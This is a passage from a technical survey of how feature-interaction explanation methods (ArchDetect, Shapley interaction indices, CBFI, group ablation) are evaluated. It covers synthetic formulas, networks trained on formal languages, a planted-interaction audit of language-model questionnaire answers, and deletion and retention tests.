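The choice of functions mattered much more in the 2020 Archipelago paper. Tsang and colleagues used 40 inputs, all equal to 1 at the point to be explained (the target) and −1 at the baseline. Three of their four functions contain conjunctions, which return 1 if every input on a list has its required value and −1 otherwise.

- F₁ contains the products of all pairs among x₁ to x₁₀, and the products of each of x₁₁ to x₂₀ with each of x₂₁ to x₃₀.
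- F₂ contains two conjunctions. One requires x₁ to x₂₀ to have their target values, and the other requires the same of x₁₁ to x₃₀.
- F₃ is like F₂, but its first conjunction requires x₁ to x₂₀ to have their baseline values.
- F₄ keeps the second conjunction of F₂. Its first one requires x₁ and x₂ to have their target values and x₃ to have its baseline value.

Each function also includes the sum of all 40 inputs, which adds main effects but no interactions. The table gives the AUC over pairs.

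| Method | F₁ | F₂ | F₃ | F₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArchDetect | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1.0 | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable |
| Two-way analysis of variance | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

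ArchDetect appears to solve three problems on which every other applicable method does little better than guessing. For x₁ and x₂ in F₂, D equals 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2 when the other 18 inputs of their conjunction have their target values, and zero in every other context. A random context, with each input equally likely to be present or absent, has a 1 in 2¹⁸ = 262,144 chance of meeting this condition. ArchDetect finds the interaction immediately because one of its two contexts meets it. Its other context, with everything else at the baseline, is what the first conjunction of F₃ requires. For F₄, each of the three pairs among x₁, x₂ and x₃ has a non-zero D in one of the two contexts.

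Tsang and colleagues acknowledge that the functions suit ArchDetect's contexts, and say that the other methods fail because they were not designed for such interactions.

It is easy to write a function that reverses the result. Suppose a conjunction requires x₁, x₂ and x₃ to have their target values and x₄, x₅ and x₆ to have their baseline values. Whichever pair we test, at least one of the other four inputs must have its target value and at least one must have its baseline value. Neither of ArchDetect's contexts satisfies both conditions, so the method gives all 15 pairs a score of zero and its AUC is 0.5. A detector that samples contexts at random would find the right one about once in 16 tries.

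The Archipelago paper rules out this case by assuming that target and baseline values do not combine to produce interactions among more than three inputs. The assumption is plausible for text, where the baseline is a blank token with no meaning, but much less so if the baseline is an average age or income. Tsang and colleagues also checked the assumption on a text model and an image model by adding random contexts to the two that ArchDetect uses. The highest-ranked pairs soon stopped changing much after the first addition. This is weak support, because random contexts would almost never reveal a long conjunction even if the model contained one.

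The Shapley interaction index would rank the pairs in F₂ perfectly if it were computed exactly. Its weights are equivalent to treating the pair as a single player, adding all players in random order and computing D when the pair's turn comes. A pair within a conjunction comes after the other 18 inputs of that conjunction with probability 1/19, so its exact score is 2/19, or about 0.11. Pairs that share no conjunction score zero. Computing the index exactly by trying every subset would take 2⁴⁰ model runs, about a trillion, so the experiment must have relied on an estimate. The score of 0.50 therefore reflects the quality of that estimate rather than of the index.

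Both Shapley indices scored an AUC of 0.51 on F₄, but they may have detected the short conjunction. Of the function's 193 true pairs, three come from the short conjunction and 190 from the long one. A detector that found all three short ones but could only guess at the rest would also have an AUC of (3 + 95)/193 = 0.51.

The Archipelago test confirms that ArchDetect works when its assumption holds. It also shows that methods relying on random samples can miss long conjunctions. It does not show that ArchDetect is the better detector in general, since its designers chose the functions to match its two contexts.

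Generating the functions at random removes some of this choice, but not all of it. In *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024) present iSHAP, a method that divides the inputs into non-overlapping groups. To test it, they split the inputs into random groups, apply a non-additive function to each group and add the results. They combine precision and recall into one score, first for whole groups and then for pairs. The two scores can differ widely. If age, sex, weight and height interact and a method reports only the first three, it scores zero for the group but has found three of the six pairs.

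iSHAP recovered the groups more accurately than n-Shapley values, a rival that scores every subset of inputs. But because the generator always makes non-overlapping groups, it never produces a function like x₁x₂ + x₂x₃. The rival can represent such a function, whereas iSHAP, like Archipelago, cannot keep its two interactions apart.

### The same formulas, before and after fitting

In an August 2026 study, Oh runs every test twice to separate the detector's errors from the model's. He first runs the detector on the true function, then on a random forest, an XGBoost model and a neural network fitted to slightly noisy data from that function. Each of his eight scenarios has eight inputs between 0 and 1.

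| Scenario | Function | Interacting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | a weighted sum of x₁ to x₄ | none |
| Pair | x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄ | (x₃, x₄) |
| Suppressor | 2x₁ − 5x₁x₂ + x₃ | (x₁, x₂) |
| Two pairs | 3x₁x₂ − 3x₃x₄ + x₅ | (x₁, x₂), (x₃, x₄) |
| Exclusive or | 1 if exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is "on", plus 0.5x₃ | (x₁, x₂) |
| Three-way | 10x₁x₂x₃ | all pairs among x₁, x₂, x₃ |
| Conditional | 4x₁x₂ if x₅ > 0.5, otherwise x₁ | all pairs among x₁, x₂, x₅ |
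| Correlated | the pair function, with x₁ and x₃ strongly correlated | (x₃, x₄) |

For each scenario, Oh trained models on 3,000 rows, explained 20 individual predictions and repeated the procedure with five random seeds. He compared his method, localized CBFI, with SHAP interaction values for the tree models and with k-SII, a variant of the Shapley interaction index whose scores add up to the prediction. CBFI scores a pair by its average D, holding all other inputs at their actual values.

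On the true functions, CBFI gave every non-interacting pair a score of zero. Its scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the analytic values and a precision@k of 0.998. k-SII did equally well, with a correlation of 0.98 and a precision@k of 1.000. Oh concludes that the two methods estimate the same kind of quantity.

On the fitted models, CBFI's precision@k dropped to 0.86 for the neural network, 0.89 for the random forest and 0.91 for XGBoost. The dedicated indices scored slightly higher, at 0.94 to 0.95 for k-SII and 0.91 for SHAP interaction values. Oh attributes the gap mainly to sampling noise in CBFI, which can hide weak interactions when a function contains several. He states that his method does not detect interactions more accurately than existing ones. Because he also designed the test, this result is easier to trust than one in his method's favor would have been.

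Detector errors do not account for all of the lost precision. In the additive scenario, Oh computed SHAP interaction values exactly, yet non-interacting pairs still scored up to 0.047 standard deviations of the output for the random forest and 0.040 for XGBoost. Oh attributes these scores to small interactions that the forests had learned but that are not in the formula, and these count as false alarms in the test.

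Another problem with using one list of pairs for every prediction is that the true pair sometimes has almost no local effect. In the pair scenario, the analytic value is 5(x₃ − 0.5)(x₄ − 0.5), which is zero whenever either input equals its average. For inputs drawn at random, its size is below 0.03 standard deviations of the output about 13 per cent of the time. The largest spurious k-SII scores for XGBoost also averaged about 0.03 standard deviations, so at those points a detector can rank a non-interacting pair first. A local precision of 0.94 may therefore be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks.

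Averaging the scores over many predictions removes most of this noise. With averaged scores, CBFI, k-SII and SHAP interaction values all ranked the true pairs first in every scenario. Friedman's H-statistic, which is already a global measure, did so for the true functions and the random forest, but its precision@k fell to 0.54 for XGBoost and 0.15 for the neural network. One likely reason is that the H-statistic is a ratio, so when two inputs hardly affect a model's output, even a slight interaction between them can make up a large share of their joint effect.

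A method can find the right pair of inputs without describing how they interact, as the comparison of OR and AND showed. Oh tested this on the fitted models, taking the correct labels from the formula and the input values. Using only the k-SII scores of x₁ and of its pair with x₂, he recovered the label in at least 99 per cent of cases when the other inputs amplified or reversed the effect of x₁, or left it unchanged. Accuracy was zero for redundant and gated inputs because his rule could not separate those two labels, though guessing between them at random would have been right about half the time. CBFI identified 74 per cent of the redundant cases and 76 per cent of the gated ones, and k-SII did about as well overall once Oh added the summed scores of the other inputs.

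### Formulas and real models

The obvious objection to all these tests is that real models do not look like the formulas, which have few, mostly independent inputs and little or no added noise. Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting and Interpreting Variable Interactions in Observational Ornithology Data*, worked with counts of prairie birds so noisy that their models predicted only slightly better than a trivial one. Such data leave little for Additive Groves to measure, because forbidding an interaction should not hurt prediction more than removing one of its inputs altogether, and removing an input does little harm when the whole model barely improves on the trivial one.

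Correlation causes a different failure. Suppose x₁ and x₂ interact, and x₃ is almost a copy of x₂. Sorokina and colleagues pointed out in 2008 that a restricted ensemble not allowed to combine x₁ with x₂ can combine x₁ with x₃ instead. Its predictions stay just as good, so the test finds no interaction. They recommend removing such near-copies first, but the result then depends on which copy the analyst keeps. Hooker's function cannot expose this weakness because its inputs are independent. Only one of Oh's eight scenarios has correlated inputs, and those two inputs do not interact with each other.

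The number of inputs seems to be less of a problem, at least for pairs. Oh hid five interacting pairs among 10 to 200 inputs and counted how many appeared in the top five. For SHAP interaction values, the share was 0.80 with 10 inputs and 0.74 with 200, although the number of possible pairs grew from 45 to 19,900. Results on the Archipelago functions suggest that long conjunctions are much harder to find.

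Defenders of formula tests can answer that a method that fails on an easy case is unlikely to succeed on a hard one. This is a good argument when the case is easy. The H-statistic's 0.15 came from a neural network with eight inputs and at most three interacting pairs, so there is little reason to trust the statistic's ranking for a larger network. The argument is weaker for F₂ and F₃, because a conjunction of 20 inputs is hard to find for any method that samples contexts. If real models rarely contain such a conjunction, failing to find it may not matter in practice. To judge a failure, we need to know how many inputs interact, how many contexts reveal the interaction, and how large it is compared with the noise.

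A high score on a known function is weaker evidence about a method than a low score. Analysis of variance was almost perfect on Hooker's function but no better than guessing on a close variant with the same sets of interacting features. A high score therefore supports a method only for models with similar input ranges, correlations and orders of interaction, and for most trained models nobody knows the orders of interaction in advance.

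## Trained models whose rules are known

Experimenters know the interactions in a formula they write, but a trained network may behave quite differently from any formula. Grey-box evaluation therefore tries to use a trained network whose rule is known. Experimenters train the network until it makes no mistakes on a task that requires a certain rule, then check whether an explanation method recovers that rule. They still don't know how the weights carry out the rule, unlike in a glass-box model, where someone sets the weights by hand.

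Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, applied this idea to interactions. They trained small networks to judge whether strings of symbols belonged to a formal language, which is a set of strings that follow a short list of rules. They used three languages:

- In the identity-rule language, the first two symbols are the same and the rest are random, so "aabcb" is valid and "cabcb" is not.
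- Dyck-2 consists of correctly nested brackets of two types. "([])" is valid, but "([)]" is not.
- In the palindrome language, the second half of a string mirrors the first half in capital letters, as in "abBA".

Each language has a list of pairs that should interact: the first two symbols, each bracket and its partner, or each letter and its mirror image. Jumelet and Zuidema created the invalid examples by making minimal changes to valid strings. In the identity-rule language they altered one of the first two symbols, and in Dyck-2 they replaced one bracket with any other bracket. The networks were LSTMs, which read a string one symbol at a time, with a single layer of only 20 hidden units. They reached 100 per cent accuracy on both the training strings and the test set, which was a random fifth of the data.

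### Average Relative Rank

To score a method, Jumelet and Zuidema arrange its pair scores in a matrix with one row and one column per symbol. In each row they look up how highly the method ranks the correct partner. The average over all rows is the Average Relative Rank:

ARR = (1/|I|) Σ R(i, j)/(N − 1), summed over the pairs (i, j) in I,

where N is the length of the string, I is the set of correct pairs, and R(i, j) is the rank of symbol j in row i, from 0 for the lowest score to N − 1 for the highest. Ranks up to N − 1 require N entries per row, so the symbol's own entry on the diagonal has to count as well.

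Suppose a method returns these invented scores for "([])":

| | ( | [ | ] | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| [ | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| ] | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| ) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

In the first row, the correct partner is ")". Its score of 0.9 is higher than the other three, so its rank is 3 and its relative rank is 3/3 = 1. In the second row, the partner "]" scores 0.5, which is higher than 0.1 and 0.4 but lower than 0.6, so its relative rank is 2/3. The relative ranks in the third and fourth rows are 2/3 and 1. The ARR is (1 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 1)/4 = 0.83. A perfect method scores 1, and a random matrix scores about 0.5.

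ARR can be high on long strings even when a method never ranks the correct partner first. If a method ranks the partner second in every row of a 20-bracket string, its ARR is 18/19, or about 0.95. ARR also ignores the size of the scores, so it tests detection and not attribution.

### How much depends on the baseline

Jumelet and Zuidema tested the two Shapley indices, Archipelago, Integrated Hessians and group ablation, which measures how much the output changes when both members of a pair are absent. They combined these methods with several baselines. In the identity-rule language, the baseline alone could move a method from failure to a perfect score:

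| Method | Zero vector | Valid strings | Invalid strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

The scores in the last two columns are averages over baselines drawn from valid or invalid strings. The network's plain second derivative, which needs no baseline, scored 0.93.

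Archipelago's formula, f(both) − f(neither), explains its results. Copying the first two symbols of a valid string into an invalid one makes it valid, so the correct pair gets a high score. Copying them into a string that was already valid changes nothing, so the same pair gets a score of about zero. The 0.24 is well below what a random matrix would get, so the method did separate the correct pair from the others but ranked it near the bottom.

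In Dyck-2, one baseline worked almost perfectly for three of the methods. It switches the type of every absent bracket, so "(" becomes "[" and "]" becomes ")".

| Method | Zero vector | Other bracket type | Valid strings | Invalid strings | Joint random draw | Draw that fits the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.884 | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| Archipelago | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.250 | 0.554 | – | – |
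| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 0.895 | 0.923 | 0.989 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.820 | 0.952 | 0.991 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | 0.723 | 0.665 | – | – |

The last column is conditional replacement.

The string "([])" and a perfect classifier, which returns 1 for valid strings and 0 for all others, show why the hand-made baseline works so well. With this baseline, a partial input is valid exactly when each bracket and its partner are both present or both absent. For the outer pair, the four-corner difference D is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 if the inner brackets are both present or both absent, and 0 otherwise. Averaged with the weights of the Shapley interaction index, this gives 4/3. For the mismatched pair "(" and "[", D is 1 in two contexts and −1 in the other two, and the weighted average is only 1/3. The pairs matched by the grammar therefore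 have the strongest interactions in this model, but mismatched pairs also interact because the classifier needs all four brackets to be right.

The same calculation raises a question about group ablation, which by Jumelet and Zuidema's printed formula is the output on the full string minus the output without the pair. Replacing both outer brackets of "([])" leaves a valid string, so the output doesn't change. Replacing "(" and "[" gives "[(])", which is invalid, so the output drops by 1. The correct partner should therefore get the lowest score in its row. The reported ARR of 1.000 makes sense only if they reversed the sign or treated the smallest drop as the strongest interaction. Anyone who repeats the test has to settle this first, since the wrong choice would turn a perfect score into the worst possible one.

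Archipelago and Integrated Hessians each scored 1.00 on the identity rule with one of the baselines, which contradicts Jumelet and Zuidema's conclusion that the two methods "consistently fail" to recover the correct interactions. The conclusion is fair for the two harder languages, where Archipelago reached at most 0.554 on brackets and 0.717 on palindromes, and Integrated Hessians at most 0.837 and 0.693. However, the comparison on brackets was uneven, because these two methods had four baselines each, while group ablation and the Shapley indices had eight, including the conditional one that suited the Shapley indices.

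Archipelago, which was perfect on the functions its designers chose, may have failed on brackets because it merges pairs. In the "([])" example, its detector correctly ranks the pairs, giving each correct pair a strength of 4 and each mismatched pair a strength of 1. But every pair has a non-zero strength, so unless the cut-off falls between 1 and 4, the method merges all four brackets into one set and can no longer tell the pairs apart. The published ARR covers detection and scoring together, so we can't tell from it which stage failed.

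On palindromes, group ablation and both Shapley indices scored 0.999 or 1.000 with valid strings as the baseline. With the zero vector as the baseline, no method scored better than a random matrix. This is worrying because the zero vector is a common default and the networks had never seen one during training.

### Whether perfect accuracy proves the rule

So far we have assumed that a network with no errors must have learned the intended rule. This is reasonable for the identity rule. Valid and invalid strings differ only in whether the first two symbols match, so the network has to compare those symbols.

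The assumption fails for Dyck-2. A valid string contains as many "(" as ")" and as many "[" as "]", and replacing any single bracket with a different one makes at least one of these pairs of counts unequal. A network could therefore reach 100 per cent accuracy on both the training and the test strings by counting brackets, without tracking how they nest. It would wrongly accept "([)]", which never appears among invalid strings made by single replacements because its counts are equal.

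A network that only counts would also have different interactions. With the same baseline as before, its Shapley interaction index is 1 for "(" and ")", 1 for "(" and "[", and 0 for "(" and "]". The correct partner for "(" is ")", but it only ties with "[" for first place, so a faithful explanation of this network would get a lower ARR than one that falsely showed the nesting structure.

The perfect scores in the Dyck-2 results suggest that these LSTMs did learn nesting, since a faithful explanation of a counting network should not reach 1.000. But this argument relies on the methods under test. If every method had scored 0.7, nobody could have told whether the methods had failed or the network had been counting. Running the network on strings such as "([)]" would show whether it had learned nesting or counting, without any explanation method.

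Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, trained recurrent networks to 100 per cent training and test accuracy on simple languages and found that some had still not learned the intended language. Their algorithm builds a small finite-state machine that imitates the network. It runs the network on strings, builds a machine from the resulting classifications, and searches for a string that the two classify differently. Any disagreement it reports is real, because the network itself classified the string. Finding none does not prove that the machine and the network are equivalent.

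*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studies 270 networks trained to classify strings with one type of bracket. Either counting or nesting gives perfect accuracy on the training data, so a separate set of strings, for which the two rules give different answers, is used to determine which rule each network follows. Networks with a certain kind of attention head, a component that links positions in the string, usually follow the nesting rule. However, some of those heads suppress the rule, so finding the expected structure inside a network does not establish what it does. Conversely, in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), networks learned bracket languages of limited depth with over 97 per cent accuracy, but their attention patterns remained uninterpretable.

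Experimenters can influence which rule a network learns. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) worked with the same two rules and estimated how each training string affects the complexity of each solution. The most influential strings were almost nested or had almost equal counts. They used these estimates to change the training data, which shifted the share of networks that followed each rule. The training data for a grey-box test should therefore include invalid strings that the unwanted rule would accept, and the finished network should be checked on more of them.

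Some tasks are small enough that an experimenter can check whether the model follows the known rule on every input. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) uses a 760-parameter transformer that adds or subtracts two integers between −9 and 9, so there are only 19 × 19 × 2 = 722 complete inputs. The network also learned to handle a mask token, for which it returns the expected result over the possible values, so inputs with missing parts are not unfamiliar to it.

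The network's correct interactions follow from arithmetic. In "5 − 3", if all numbers and both operators are equally likely, the expected result is 5 with only the 5 present, 0 with only the minus sign or only the 3, and −3 with the minus sign and the 3 together. The operator and the second number therefore have D = −3 − 0 − 0 + 0 = −3. Adding the 5 to the context gives 2 − 5 − 5 + 5, which is also −3. Since D is the same in every context, the usual indices all give this pair a value of −3. The other two pairs have no interaction. The published comparison covers four illustrative inputs, but the network could also be used as a scored test of attribution, which ARR cannot provide. The test would be very easy, because each expression has only three parts and one interacting pair.

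A network that follows the right rule can still contain other interactions. Perfect classification determines only which side of the threshold each output falls on, so two perfect networks can have different interaction scores. Networks trained on continuous targets can also contain extra interactions. The method in *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) checks whether a second fitted model reproduces each interaction found in the first. On additive data with 50 inputs, where no pair truly interacts, a version that only compared pairs with one another kept 403 of the 1,225 pairs because the two fitted networks shared small artefacts. Setting a minimum interaction size solved this problem. The false pairs typically accounted for 0.16 per cent of the spread of the network's predictions, while the true pairs in another design accounted for 24 per cent.

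### From brackets to English

Jumelet and Zuidema then tried their procedure on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, after training it on CoLA, a collection of English sentences labelled for whether each is linguistically acceptable. No grammar lists the interactions that this task requires, so they instead used dependency parses, which link each word to its "parent", the word it depends on, as an adjective depends on its noun. They assumed that a word should interact strongly with its parent and calculated the ARR accordingly. They kept only sentences of up to 14 tokens so that they could compute the Shapley indices exactly.

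| Method | Zero vector | Padding token | Random words | Joint random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.702 | 0.757 | 0.518 | 0.491 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.746 | 0.668 | 0.714 | 0.696 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.741 | 0.708 | 0.704 | 0.658 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.577 | 0.516 | – | – |

The best score, 0.757, means that a word's parent typically outranks about three-quarters of the other entries in its row, which is clearly better than chance. But the baselines ranked differently than they did on brackets, so the bracket results would have been a poor guide to choosing a baseline for RoBERTa. The zero vector, the worst baseline for the Shapley indices on brackets, was the best one here. Group ablation with a joint random draw fell from 0.938 on brackets to no better than chance.

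Jumelet and Zuidema suggest that either a method's success on formal languages does not predict its success on a language model, or it does and RoBERTa relies less on dependency structure than they expected. The difficulty is showing that a method found faithful on small, controlled models is also faithful on large ones, which they call the attribution generalisation problem. They describe it as a key open problem, though they think it is too early to conclude that small tasks can never be predictive.

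The experiment does not show which reading is right, because there is no independent evidence of which interactions RoBERTa uses. Two other results give some support to the second reading. The scores correlated only weakly (0.14) with the model's judgement of whether a sentence was acceptable, so dependency structure probably explains little of what the model does. The scores also fell as sentences got longer, with a correlation of −0.38 for the best combination. Jumelet and Zuidema attribute this to the greater number of competing words, but ARR already adjusts for length, and a random matrix scores about 0.5 on short and long sentences alike. The decline may instead mean that parent words matter less to the model in longer sentences. Neither result explains why the best baseline changed, which seems to fit the first reading better.

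### Planting interactions in a language model's answers

Another approach is to add known interactions to the output of a large model. *LLM GerryMandering* does this in an audit benchmark about identity. The auditors wrote descriptions of 10,000 invented Indian people with six attributes: gender identity, age, sexual orientation, social class, religion and caste. Language models then rated each person on 82 questionnaire items about personality, anxiety and depression. The benchmark tests for interactions between two attribute values, such as "transgender" and "queer".

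The auditors built the datasets from the answers of three models: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Ministral 8B. To create data without interactions, they rebuilt each person's answers by starting with the average answer over everyone and adding the average shift for each of the person's six attribute values. They then added back the difference between the original answer and this sum, with its sign chosen at random. A real interaction pushes these differences in the same direction for everyone with a given combination of values, so random signs cancel it but preserve the main effects and the size of the noise. The auditors then planted interactions by shifting the answers for a few of the 738 combinations by a known amount.

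The benchmark has four main scenarios. In the first, the auditors round the answers to whole numbers, as on a real questionnaire. In the second, they put the entire interaction into one questionnaire item. In the third, they add several interactions within the same pair of attributes. In the fourth, they add a pattern that their own method, ADDIS, had found between gender identity and sexual orientation in real answers, and they concede that this pattern favours ADDIS.

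ADDIS fits a model with no interaction terms and measures how far the average answers for a combination lie from the model's prediction. Many existing audits instead report a combination if it lies further from the average than either attribute alone. If being a woman adds 3 points of anxiety and being Muslim adds 4 points of depression, a Muslim woman is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the average. This is more than 3 or 4, so these audits would report the combination even though the two effects only add up.

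In the table, a false alarm means that the method reported at least one interaction in a dataset with nothing planted. The other columns give recall and precision. The planted shifts are one standard deviation of the residuals for continuous answers and two standard deviations for rounded answers.

| Method | False alarms, continuous | Real pattern | Single item | False alarms, rounded | Rounded |
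|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADDIS | 8.7% | 84% / 0.99 | 53% / 0.98 | 20.0% | 78% / 0.72 |
| Simple rule, usual test | 100% | 48% / 0.06 | – | 100% | 66% / 0.18 |
| Simple rule, corrected test | 2.7% | 32% / 0.99 | – | 5.3% | 69% / 0.98 |
| Regression per item, robust errors | 9.3% | 76% / 0.98 | 97% / 0.53 | 99.3% | 59% / 0.20 |
| Regression per item, classical errors | 36.0% | 78% / 0.93 | 99% / 0.15 | 100% | 86% / 0.20 |
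| MAIHDA | – | – | – | 96.7% | 76% / 0.28 |
| PERMANOVA | – | – | – | 73.3% | 73% / 0.02 |

MAIHDA is a model from epidemiology that gives each subgroup its own random shift. PERMANOVA tests a whole pair of attributes at once and cannot identify which combination is responsible, which explains much of its low precision.

The usual test for the simple rule checks whether identity has any effect, so main effects alone are enough for a positive result. This produced an average of 66 false findings per dataset. Correcting the test removed nearly all of them, but the rule then could not detect many real interactions. When the auditors planted a shift of 0.4 standard deviations at a right angle to the combined main effects, the corrected rule found none of these interactions and ADDIS found 53 per cent. ADDIS can also miss interactions in a single item, because it measures one distance over all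 items and so dilutes the effect. The regressions nearly always found these single-item interactions. In the third scenario, ADDIS had slightly higher recall than regression with robust errors (0.95 against 0.88).

Rounding can create an interaction that nobody planted, which complicates what counts as a false alarm. Suppose the underlying score is 2.2, two attributes add 0.2 each, and scores above 2.5 round up to 3. Without either attribute, the score rounds to 2. Either one alone gives 2.4, which also rounds to 2, but both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3. On the questionnaire's scale, D = 3 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 1. The auditors did not count a report as a false alarm if rounding alone had created a detectable interaction. If those reports are counted, ADDIS raises false alarms in 40 per cent of datasets instead of 20. The auditors publish both figures and acknowledge that their pre-registered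 plan, read literally, requires the stricter one. ADDIS describes the rounded answers correctly in these cases, so the 40 per cent figure counts some correct findings as mistakes.

In this benchmark, the auditors planted the interactions directly in the answers, so it doesn't matter whether a network learned the intended rule. However, no language model computes these interactions. The results therefore show how well a statistical method finds a shift of known size amid realistic main effects and noise, but not whether an explanation of a model's internal workings or of a single prediction is correct.

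The auditors checked some findings on the real models by computing four-corner differences from their output, changing two labels in the same description and keeping everything else fixed. This confirmed the interaction between "transgender" and "queer" in all 13 open models. It also found an interaction between caste and class in 12 of them, which ADDIS had missed because too few of the invented people had the relevant combinations. However, the direction of the interaction between "transgender" and "queer" depended on the prompt. With the original wording, 10 of the 13 models attributed less anxiety to queer transgender people than expected from the labels' separate effects. Only five of 12 models did so with a second wording, and one of 12 with a third.

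## Deletion and retention tests

Deletion and retention tests are popular because they need no list of the true interactions. A deletion test removes the inputs that an explanation names and measures how far the output falls. A retention test keeps only those inputs and measures how much of the output survives. For a model f, a full input x and a set S of named inputs,

deletion score = f(x) − f(x without S)

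retention score = f(S alone) − f(no inputs).

Researchers also call the two tests comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, give the usual versions for a text of L words ranked by importance. Both average over every cut-off l from 0 to L:

comprehensiveness = Σ [f(x) − f(x without the top l words)]/(L + 1)

sufficiency = Σ [f(x) − f(the top l words alone)]/(L + 1).

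A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, because this version of sufficiency measures how much of the output is lost when only the retained words are used as input.

Both tests assume that changing an important input should change the output a lot. An evaluator can check this on any model they can run. Testing a 19-word sentence, the average length in Zhou and Shah's data, takes fewer than 40 runs of the model.

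### How deletion rewards the wrong pair

The principle works reasonably well for single inputs but fails for pairs. For example, the function f = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ has two true interactions, (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄). If every input is 1 and the baseline is zero, the full output is 2.

| | True pair (x₁, x₂) | False pair (x₁, x₃) |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion score | 1 | 2 |
| Retention score | 1 | 0 |
| Four-corner difference D | 1 | 0 |

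Deleting x₁ and x₂ removes only one of the two products. Deleting x₁ and x₃ removes both, so the deletion test gives x₁ and x₃, which don't interact, twice the score of x₁ and x₂, which do.

This isn't a quirk of the example. With all other inputs present, rearranging the four corners gives

drop from deleting both = drop from deleting the first + drop from deleting the second − D.

A positive interaction lowers the deletion score, and a negative one raises it. Zhou and Shah mention the review "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", where removing any one of the three adjectives changes little because the others express the same opinion. Deletion is good at finding this kind of redundancy, but it penalises inputs that work only in combination.

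In retention, the interaction has the opposite sign, so a positive interaction raises the score. A pair's retention score equals its Archipelago score, so a retention test of one set at a time will always favour Archipelago's scorer. The retention score is also sensitive to main effects, as the Archipelago score is. If we add 3x₅ + 3x₆ to the function, the pair (x₅, x₆) gets a retention score of 6 even though the two features don't interact, while (x₁, x₂) still gets 1.

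Each test uses two of the four model runs that D requires. An evaluator who also deletes each input separately can subtract the single drops from the joint drop to get −D. This takes two more runs per pair and makes the deletion test a direct measurement of the interaction.

### Pooling the named inputs

An explanation usually names several pairs of inputs, and evaluators usually pool those inputs before deleting any. The correct explanation {(x₁, x₂), (x₃, x₄)} and the incorrect {(x₁, x₃), (x₂, x₄)} both produce the same pool of four inputs. In both cases, deleting the pool lowers the output by 2, and keeping it preserves the full output. The test therefore can't distinguish the two explanations, because pooling discards the information about which inputs were paired.

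Adding the pairs one at a time recovers some of that information, but not in a useful form. After one and two pairs, the deletion scores are 1 and 2 for the correct explanation and 2 and 2 for the incorrect one, so the incorrect one has the better average. The retention scores are 1 and 2 for the correct explanation and 0 and 2 for the incorrect one, which favours the correct one.

A more general problem is that no ranking of pairs can beat the best ranking of single inputs on either test when the number of inputs is equal, even if the model's output depends entirely on pairs. Adding pairs only enlarges the pool, so ranking single inputs in the order they enter it produces the same pools.

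Zhou and Shah show that the best ranking of words isn't hard to approximate. Since comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on how an explanation ranks the words, they search for the ranking that maximises the difference between the two scores. The result is a near-optimal explanation under these tests, yet it lists only single words and no interactions. On a RoBERTa model that classifies film reviews, the search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a sufficiency of 0.020. LIME, the best of the established methods they tried, reached 0.682 and 0.033, and a random ranking 0.218 and 0.212. They worried that such explanations might exploit the metric, but found no strong evidence of this.

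### Single tokens, token pairs and span pairs on one scale

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025) made the broadest comparison of this kind in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*. They compared explanations that score single tokens (words or pieces of words), pairs of tokens, and pairs of spans (runs of neighbouring tokens). They fine-tuned two small language models, BERT and BART, on two tasks, SNLI and FEVER. In both tasks, the model decides whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The texts are a premise and a hypothesis in SNLI, and a piece of evidence and a claim in FEVER. Every scored pair links a token or span in one text to one in the other.

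Sun and colleagues produced each type of explanation with three techniques, based on Shapley values, attention weights and Integrated Gradients. With two datasets and two models, this gave 12 comparisons between the types. To get span pairs, they ran a community-detection algorithm that groups tokens with strong links, then averaged the token-pair scores within each group.

Not all of the token-pair scores measure non-additive interactions. The Shapley version takes the importance of one token when the other is present, and averages this over both directions. For f = x₁ + x₂, it gives the pair a score of 1/2, although the function is additive. Two tokens that matter separately can therefore rank high as a pair.

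A fair comparison has to account for the number of tokens in each explanation, because the top item is one token in a single-token explanation, two in a token-pair explanation and often many more in a span-pair explanation. Sun and colleagues use a dynamic threshold. For each example, they count the distinct tokens in the top k span pairs, then take enough single tokens or token pairs to reach the same count. If the top three span pairs cover 11 tokens, they take the 11 highest-ranked tokens from the single-token method. They then mask either those tokens or all the others and record whether the predicted class changes.

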